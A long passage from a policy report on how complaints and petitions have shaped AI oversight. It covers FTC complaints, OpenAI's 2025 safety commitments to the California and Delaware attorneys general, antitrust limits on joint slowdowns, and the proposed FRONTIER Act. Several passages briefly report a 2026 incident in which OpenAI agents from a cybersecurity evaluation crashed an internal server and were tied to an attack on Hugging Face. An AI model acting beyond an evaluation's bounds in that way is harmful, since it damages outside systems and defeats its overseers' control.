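But the FTC had other reasons to investigate. A bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details that March, and the agency asked about it. ChatGPT was also getting a lot of attention nationwide, and the FTC's leaders had warned publicly that existing law applied to AI.

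The more reasons an agency already has to act, the less likely it is that a complaint made the difference. Suppose the FTC had a 60% chance of investigating OpenAI that summer without the complaint and a 70% chance with it. If an investigation followed, the probability that the complaint had made the difference would be (70 − 60) ÷ 70, or about one in seven. The real percentages are unknown. The FTC has never announced the outcome of the investigation, and GPT-4 stayed on the market throughout.

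Another campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed a complaint with the FTC on October 29, 2024. *In re OpenAI* (2024) asked for an investigation of the company and an injunction against it. No public action is known to have followed that complaint either.

EPIC has had more success with other technology companies. In 2010 it complained about Google Buzz, a social network that had exposed some Gmail users' contacts, and in 2011 Google accepted a settlement that required a privacy programme and independent audits for 20 years. The FTC mentioned EPIC's complaint when it announced the settlement, which is much better evidence of influence than the fact that the settlement followed the complaint. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over claims that it had broken the agreement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser.

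The FTC also invites public comments on a proposed settlement before making it final. In its 2024 complaint, EPIC lists comments it had submitted on settlements with Uber and PayPal. A group could therefore still criticise the commitments in a settlement even if its own complaint had not led the FTC to open the case. Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act does not guarantee that opportunity.

The FTC's most recent and widest investigation covers the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on September 30, 2026. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the attack, the most famous AI incident of the year, did not trigger the investigation, although it may well have changed what the FTC was looking for. Nothing public connects the investigation to a private complaint.

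## The safety commitments OpenAI gave two attorneys general in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. It also promised that directors would ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. Campaign groups, foundations, unions and former employees had spent months asking the two officials to intervene. This is probably the closest that private filings have come to producing negotiated safety commitments from a frontier AI developer, although both officials were already looking into OpenAI when most of the filings arrived.

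### Why two states could hold up the deal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with the nonprofit in control and a cap on investors' profits.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science.

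Charity law ties a nonprofit's assets to its purpose. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its managers abandon that purpose, so the state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity". California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on a state law that covers out-of-state charities doing business or holding assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

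Either official could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have been very expensive for OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that its recent investors had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". If $20 billion depended on finishing by a certain date, and a lawsuit had a one in five chance of delaying the restructuring past that date, the expected loss of funding would be $4 billion, or 4,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

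### Who asked for what

In January 2024, Public Citizen asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status. On January 29, 2025, a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and Latino Prosperity asked him to take immediate legal action to protect OpenAI's charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025)). The coalition later took the name EyesOnOpenAI.

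On April 9 the coalition filed a longer request, signed by more than fifty organisations. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) invoked Bonta's power to enforce charitable trusts and argued that OpenAI had already let private investors benefit from charitable assets. The coalition wanted him to investigate and sue, halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the assets and transfer them to independent nonprofits. In the 1990s, California regulators had similarly made nonprofit health providers fund independent foundations when they became for-profit companies.

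Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the filing as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. The petition's summary cites his duty to protect charitable assets but no deadline for a response, so the petition seems to have given the coalition much less power to make him respond than a Section 301 petition would.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival developer, applied with Shivon Zilis for "relator status", which would have let them sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that Bonta's office refused on April 14. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the office did not see how Musk's lawsuit served the public interest.

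More than thirty people and groups, including former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter to both attorneys general that became public on April 23. The letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), relied mainly on the legal duty of the nonprofit's directors to advance its charitable purpose. The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI, because it could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI. They asked the officials to put 13 sets of questions to OpenAI, stop the restructuring and preserve six safeguards, most of which OpenAI had previously promised.

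### The officials' review

On May 5, less than two weeks after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation.

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition. They said the coalition was asking Bonta to block a plan that no longer existed, and that the health cases of the 1990s had depended on statutes specific to health facilities. They also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets, saying the nonprofit had received a stake in the subsidiary at fair value in 2019. They chose not to argue about the limits of Bonta's authority while OpenAI and Bonta were cooperating, so the negotiations never tested those limits.

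The review went on for another five months. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The coalition was not satisfied with the new plan and still asked for an independent charity. In August, more than 100 people signed an open letter calling on OpenAI to be more transparent (Encode, 2025).

In early September the two officials wrote to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. They cited the suicide of a California teenager and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long conversations with the chatbot. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement.

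The letter did not prescribe particular measures. "We leave it to them for the how," Bonta said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*. OpenAI had announced parental controls that same week, and its chair, Bret Taylor, promised to address the officials' concerns.

### What OpenAI agreed to

California and OpenAI signed an agreement on October 27, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day with largely the same conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main safety terms:

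- **The Safety and Security Committee** remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- **The committee's chair**, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.
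- **The company's directors** may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.
- **The nonprofit** appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in its special voting rights or a move out of the state. It must also give notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

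The agreement requires notice of these changes but does not expressly let California veto any of them, so the attorney general might have three weeks to study a complicated transaction and go to court. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which should help.

The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. But the nonprofit controls the company's board only while it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.

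The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute over the agreement. It sets no fine for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. The petitioners are not parties to the agreement and gain no right to enforce it.

### What the petitioners got

The table compares the final deal with the main requests in the Not For Private Gain letter and the coalition's April petition. "Refused" means only that the deal left the request out.

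| Request | Source | Result | The final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Letter | Partly granted | It appoints directors and oversees safety, but no longer manages the business |
| Put the mission above profit | Letter | Partly granted | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Let attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest enforce the mission | Letter | Partly granted | The attorneys general can enforce the deal; outsiders gain no new right |
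| Keep the promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Letter | Granted | The company adopts the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise |
| Have officials or an independent body oversee the changes | Letter | Granted | Meetings, notices and annual reports |
| Give the board staff and a budget for oversight | Letter | Partly granted | "Reasonable" resources, with no minimum |
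| Keep the cap on investors' profits | Letter | Refused | The nonprofit receives 26% of the company instead, and possibly more shares later |
| Leave AGI under the nonprofit's ownership or control | Letter | Refused | No such right |
| Halt the restructuring | Both | Partly granted | OpenAI dropped its first plan, and the officials allowed the second |
| Establish the full value of the charitable assets | Petition | Partly granted | Delaware hired a financial adviser, but the coalition was still asking for an independent valuation in 2026 |
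| Move the assets to independent charities | Petition | Refused | OpenAI's own nonprofit keeps them |

Requests about who decides safety questions were much more successful than requests about money and ownership, and they were also easier for OpenAI to accept. According to the agreement, the committee's powers date from September 2024, so on this point OpenAI mostly promised to keep an arrangement it already had.

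Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It pointed out that Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards. If the others put the company first, the nonprofit's power to dismiss them means little. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

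The officials also pursued their own goals. In a statement carried by TipRanks, Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California alongside safety among the concessions he had won. As in an anti-dumping settlement, the people who had filed did not decide the terms.

### Did the filings make the difference?

The coalition's filings did not start either review. Jennings began hers on October 9, 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans. By January 8, 2025, Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for information about the restructuring and the value of its assets (The Markup (2025)). The coalition made its first request three weeks later. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, so Public Citizen's 2024 letter came early enough to have influenced him, but no public evidence shows that it did.

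Each party has explained the May 2025 reversal in a way that suits it. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and did not mention the petitioners. OpenAI credited talks with both offices and "consultation with civic leaders", in a letter that also tried to win those leaders over. The coalition says it was one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the dates.

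Similarities between the requests and the final terms are also weak evidence of the petitioners' influence. The letter's list of safeguards came largely from OpenAI's Charter and Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, both of which the officials could have read themselves. The petitioners more plausibly influenced the promise to help a safety-conscious rival, because they asked for it specifically and a lawyer in Jennings' office later called the Charter "one of the key concessions".

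Even without the filings, the two states would probably have reviewed the restructuring and obtained some commitments, since they had the power and staff to do so and OpenAI was in a hurry. But they might have settled for less. The filings gave them free legal analysis and made it politically harder to approve the original plan. The petitioners therefore probably affected the terms of the deal more than whether there was one.

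### The agreement since 2025

On May 6, 2026, the coalition wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the agreement. It relied on evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that raised doubts about the board's independence. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether its governance provided real oversight. Bonta is not publicly known to have reopened the deal.

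The trial also produced the best evidence that the safety committee is active. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. It is unclear what the committee was worried about, or whether it would have acted differently without the agreement.

The July attack on Hugging Face was a much harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the public record in September and found that OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about these events before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee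 is overseeing its investigation.

The same review assessed twenty commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, largely because outsiders had no way to check. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. These ratings come from critics who had campaigned against the restructuring, not from the state. At the time of the review, OpenAI had not published its first annual report or named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, both due around late October.

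Neither state is publicly known to have invoked the agreement since July. California's November lawsuit over the attack relies instead on consumer protection and nuisance claims, which were probably easier to bring. To show that directors had put profit before safety, the state would need records of what they knew and discussed. For the claims it brought, it could compare OpenAI's public assurances with what its agents did. The regular meetings may have helped Bonta's office follow events, but their contents are confidential.

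### A transaction the state could block

The case depended on several conditions that would be hard to reproduce:

- OpenAI was a charity with a written mission about AGI, so the attorneys general could treat safety as part of its legal purpose. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and charity law gives a state no similar hold over them.
- OpenAI wanted to do something that the states could contest in court. A developer that trains or releases a model usually needs no such permission.
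- Its investors wanted the change soon, which made delay expensive.
- Both officials were willing to negotiate for safety and not only for the value of the assets.

Governments could gain similar leverage by attaching conditions to other approvals, such as for a merger or a data centre, if the law let officials consider safety. But a developer can avoid this pressure by not proposing the deal or project, and the authority loses much of its leverage once it grants approval. California, for example, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for promises that it now has to monitor and enforce.

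OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public may give the states another opportunity. The sale would trigger the 21-day notice if it materially weakened the nonprofit's special voting rights, and investors would again want to know whether an attorney general meant to object.

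## Developers who ask the state to approve or require joint commitments

OpenAI's 2025 promises bound only OpenAI. A developer that accepts costly safety limits alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that accept none. If developers instead agree to slow down together, they may break competition law. In 2026 several leading developers raised this problem with the US government, which already has procedures for companies that want to cooperate with competitors.

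### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or slow down. If both race, each earns $5 billion. If both slow down, each earns $7 billion, because they have fewer accidents to pay for. If only one slows down, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $9 billion. Each developer earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. If a binding agreement made both slow down, each would earn $2 billion more.

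Two firms that fix prices can face the same payoffs, except that their extra $2 billion comes from customers. A joint slowdown could prevent accidents and also let developers keep charging full price for older models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries instead that fear of antitrust law could deter cooperation that would clearly benefit the public.

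The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a "naked" agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, without examining its effects. If the restriction is part of a genuine collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. Developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would still be racing each other.

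Good motives may not do much to protect developers' joint commitments from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

Lawyers disagree about how far that reasoning applies to AI. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases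 as a side effect. Lawrence's argument seems stronger for a joint test that delays some releases than for a simple cap on computing power.

Safety cooperation can also turn into an agreement to do the minimum. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, which cost them about $1 billion in fines.

*Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

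- each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure
- developers agree in advance to pause together
- developers share an auditor, and all of them pause if any model fails its tests
- the law requires developers to test their models and pause

The second and third versions carry the most antitrust risk because they depend on an agreement between competitors. The fourth largely avoids this risk because obeying a law is not conspiracy.

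### Three ways to ask for permission

| | Business review letter (US) | Section 708 agreement (US) | Authorisation (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | Companies | A federal official | Companies |
| **Test** | Whether the Justice Department currently intends to sue | The agreement is necessary for national defence, and nothing less anticompetitive would work | The public benefit outweighs the public harm |
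| **Protection** | A statement of intent, which does not bind states or private plaintiffs | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Immunity from public and private cases under Australian competition law |
| **Time** | No fixed deadline; often months | No fixed deadline; about three months from public meeting to agreement in 2020 | Six months, with a possible extension |

To get a business review letter, a company describes a plan to the Antitrust Division and supplies the relevant documents. The Division does not review conduct that has already begun, and it may decline to give an opinion. Even after stating that it does not intend to challenge a plan, the Division can still sue. But it says it has never brought criminal charges in such a case when the company had fully disclosed the plan.

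In spring 2020, five distributors of medical supplies, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, asked the Justice Department's Antitrust Division whether they could work together to get protective equipment to hospitals. Under a fast-track procedure for the pandemic, the Division said within about a week that it would not object. Developers planning a slowdown would have a harder case to make, because the distributors wanted to increase supply and had promised not to use the arrangement to raise prices or reduce output.

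The government could also publish general guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful template for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but says it does not settle whether rivals can coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A Lawfare article suggested that the agencies issue guidance saying they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

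Companies now have less guidance on collaborating with competitors. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new guidelines should cover.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives much stronger protection, but companies cannot start the process themselves. The President, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, and can then invite companies to draft a voluntary agreement. Before the agreement takes effect, the official must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less anticompetitive could reasonably achieve its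 purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. FEMA held a public meeting in May. The agreement took effect in August, and the first detailed plan under it, which covered protective equipment, followed in December.

The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about models that can carry out cyberattacks might qualify. Congress also exempted section 708 from the expiry date that applies to most of the Act. The main obstacle is that an official has to want the agreement, and officials have no duty to reply to a developer that suggests one.

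Australia has the closest thing to a petition right for competitors that want to cooperate. They apply to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which publishes the application, invites comments and issues a draft decision before the final one. If the ACCC misses its deadline, the law normally treats the application as granted. The ACCC can attach conditions, and people with a sufficient interest can ask a tribunal to review the decision. In urgent cases, the ACCC can give interim permission within days, as it did in March 2020 for supermarkets that wanted to coordinate supplies.

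One authorised agreement resembled a safety pact. From 1992, makers of infant formula in Australia agreed not to advertise it to the public, in order to protect breastfeeding. The ACCC and its predecessor repeatedly authorised versions of this agreement. In early 2025 the ACCC refused to reauthorise it, after years of complaints that it was voluntary and left out retailers and toddler milk, and the government said it would legislate instead. An AI agreement could also lose its authorisation if important developers stayed outside it. An Australian authorisation would also not protect anyone from a lawsuit in California.

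### The industry codes of 1933

The United States once let industries propose their own rules, with much wider effects than any of these procedures. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, a trade association could ask the President to approve a "code of fair competition". To approve a code, he had to find that the association was representative and that the code was not designed to promote monopolies or oppress small businesses. He could also add conditions or impose a code himself.

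An approved code bound every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it. Violators faced a fine of up to $500 per offence, and each day of violation counted as a separate offence. The Act exempted the codes from antitrust law.

President Roosevelt approved the first code, for cotton textiles, that July. It set minimum wages, ended child labour in the mills and limited most mills' machines to two 40-hour shifts a week. The mill owners had been trying to reduce output for years, so the limit on machine hours suited them. A cap on the computing power AI developers can use for training would raise similar suspicions that it served the developers' own interests.

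The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years. It relied heavily on the associations for drafts and information, and many codes restricted price cuts. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies were using codes against smaller ones. Economists still disagree about the codes' overall effect. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) estimated that the codes and later labour policies caused much of the recovery's weakness, while Gauti Eggertsson (2012) argued that they helped by ending expectations of falling prices.

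In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, had appealed their convictions for breaking the poultry code, including its rules on wages and on selling unfit chickens. The Court held that Congress could not give the President almost unlimited discretion to make law, or give that power to trade associations. It also held that Congress had no power to regulate the brothers' local business in this way.

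In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding terms for the rest. In 1940 it accepted a more limited role for industry, upholding a revised coal law under which local boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them. Congress could probably let AI developers propose safety rules in the same way, if a public agency made the decision under a reasonably clear standard.

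That would address the constitutional problem more fully than the economic one. An agency without its own technical staff might approve whatever the largest developers drafted, as federal officials often did in 1933. The agency would need to reject terms that had little to do with safety and hear from companies and customers who had not helped write the proposal.

### What developers asked for in 2026

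In July, employees of the leading developers acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in their "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, but they did not apply for approval of any particular agreement.

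Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked for mandatory rules. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That month Anthropic also raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

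On September 12 Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight describe three steps:

1. Developers give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems and training, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass further safety checks before its developer continued. Limits could also apply to computing power, or to the use of AI to improve AI.
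3. Democratic and non-democratic governments coordinate, with inspections to check compliance. (The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue later that month.)

The second step creates the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would "require government support", possibly through mediation or antitrust waivers. But according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he considered regulating every American frontier developer the most effective approach because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate.

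According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and argued that developers already have strong reasons to fix unsafe models.

The supporters also disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He may have been thinking of information sharing and joint safety work, which carry much less legal risk than agreements to limit development.

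Officials were mostly sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Antitrust Division, was more open and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. He is probably right about sharing information on a dangerous flaw, but it is still unsettled whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

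Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argued that a company gains an advantage by limiting itself if the state then imposes the same limit on everyone else. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The suspicion is reasonable, since petitioners in anti-dumping cases have also used public procedures against rivals. But it does not show that the limits would be bad for the public, and an agency could exempt small developers whose models pose little risk.

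Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) generally opposed a special exemption, though many wanted official guidance and several recommended business review letters. One said antitrust agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, because they lack the expertise and would soon be weighing other social goals too. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers anonymously, but they match what most officials had said.

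Congress was considering a narrower bill, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their technology. NDTV Profit's description of the bill does not mention agreements to slow development.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, before any government decision, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, mostly through their leaders' public statements on September 12, and that this had reduced the value of subscriptions. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

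The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and showing that several executives praised the same essay may not be enough. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%, they would lose $240 million a year and could claim $720 million. A favourable letter from the Justice Department might influence the judge, but it could not stop the case.

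### Has anyone filed a formal request?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have requested a business review letter or Australian authorisation for a joint slowdown, and no official is known to have started a section 708 agreement for one. On September 17, five days after Amodei's essay, Woodward said nobody from the companies had even asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

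Koenig (2026) reported on October 7, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. This seems to have been lobbying, which the government has no duty to respond to. The Justice Department normally publishes a business review request only when it answers, so there could be a pending request that isn't public. Australian applications go on a public register, and the US government must announce meetings to develop a section 708 agreement, so either would be much harder to miss.

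The developers may have had good reasons not to file. A business review request needs a specific plan, and Amodei's essay left the limits to later negotiation. An unfavourable answer would become public and could help private plaintiffs. A request to share information about escaped agents would be much easier to approve than a request for a joint cap on training, and developers might learn from the answer how much further their cooperation could go.

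### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord is much less ambitious than Amodei's second step. Each company can fulfill the accord's promises on its own, so they pose little antitrust risk, and they do not stop anyone from racing. This may explain why Meta could sign after Zuckerberg had declined to support a slowdown.

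If the companies later used the accord to agree on release dates, the President's involvement would probably not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The scheme had grown out of cooperation under the 1933 Act. The Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity.

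In a December memo on corporate use of AI, the Justice Department cited the accord and told companies to have rigorous internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. A company that ignored the accord might therefore look worse in an investigation of some other offence, but ignoring it is not itself an offence.

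### Private oversight in exchange for liability protection

Besides antitrust protection, governments could offer developers protection from some lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be optional, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

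Each developer would join separately, so rivals would not need to agree on anything. The protection could also offset the cost of safety work. If a developer expected to pay $100 million a year in misuse claims, and certification cost $30 million and removed 80% of those claims, joining would save it $50 million a year. A developer that expected only $20 million in claims would avoid $16 million of them but lose $14 million overall, so it would stay out unless certification also helped it win customers.

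The main objection is that the private overseers would compete for developers' business and might do so by going easy on them. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose products they rated paid their fees. The American Conservative, a critic of Amodei's plan, reports that Anthropic is already paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If an overseer approved a dangerous model, the law might prevent victims from suing the developer.

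Ball answers that the government would supervise the overseers and could revoke the licence of one that was too lax, which would put its clients' protection at risk. This gives developers a reason to choose a credible overseer, provided the government can recognise a weak one before an accident. To do that, the government would need much of the technical expertise that the scheme was meant to get from the private sector.

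## How a petition right for frontier AI safety could be built

None of the existing channels lets an outsider demand a reasoned decision about a particular frontier model by a fixed date. A legislature could create such a right by combining parts of existing laws in other fields. The two designs below do this, and neither comes from a published proposal. In the domestic version, private parties petition an American regulator about a developer or a model. In the international version, a petition obliges a government to raise a foreign developer's practices with that developer's own government.

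### The FRONTIER Act

The domestic version needs a regulator with power over frontier models, which the United States lacks. The FRONTIER Act would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

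The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive incident reports. The biggest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

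The bill gives private parties no way to require the government to act on a safety concern. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident, which the bill defines more broadly than California does by including any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. But the Under Secretary "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, the same distinction as in SB 53. The only private party with a right to a quick decision is a developer under an emergency order. It can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days and give written reasons for any refusal.

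The bill would still help petitioners indirectly. The Under Secretary would make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the general right to petition for a rule would apply. A campaign group could ask for stricter minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the agency could not reply that it had no authority over frontier models. However, the agency would have no firm deadline to answer, and such a petition could not deal with a single dangerous model. The Under Secretary also couldn't extend the law to smaller developers, because the bill allows the size thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

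Congress could add a private trigger in several places:

- It could require the Under Secretary to review and answer incident reports from qualified outsiders as well as from developers.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance after a safety incident. A petition could request one.
- A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A panel of scientists could have the same duty.

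Under section 8, federal officials can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order, unless another law authorises the restriction and expressly refers to section 8. If the petition clause did not include that reference, a petitioner could win an investigation and still be unable to get the model suspended.

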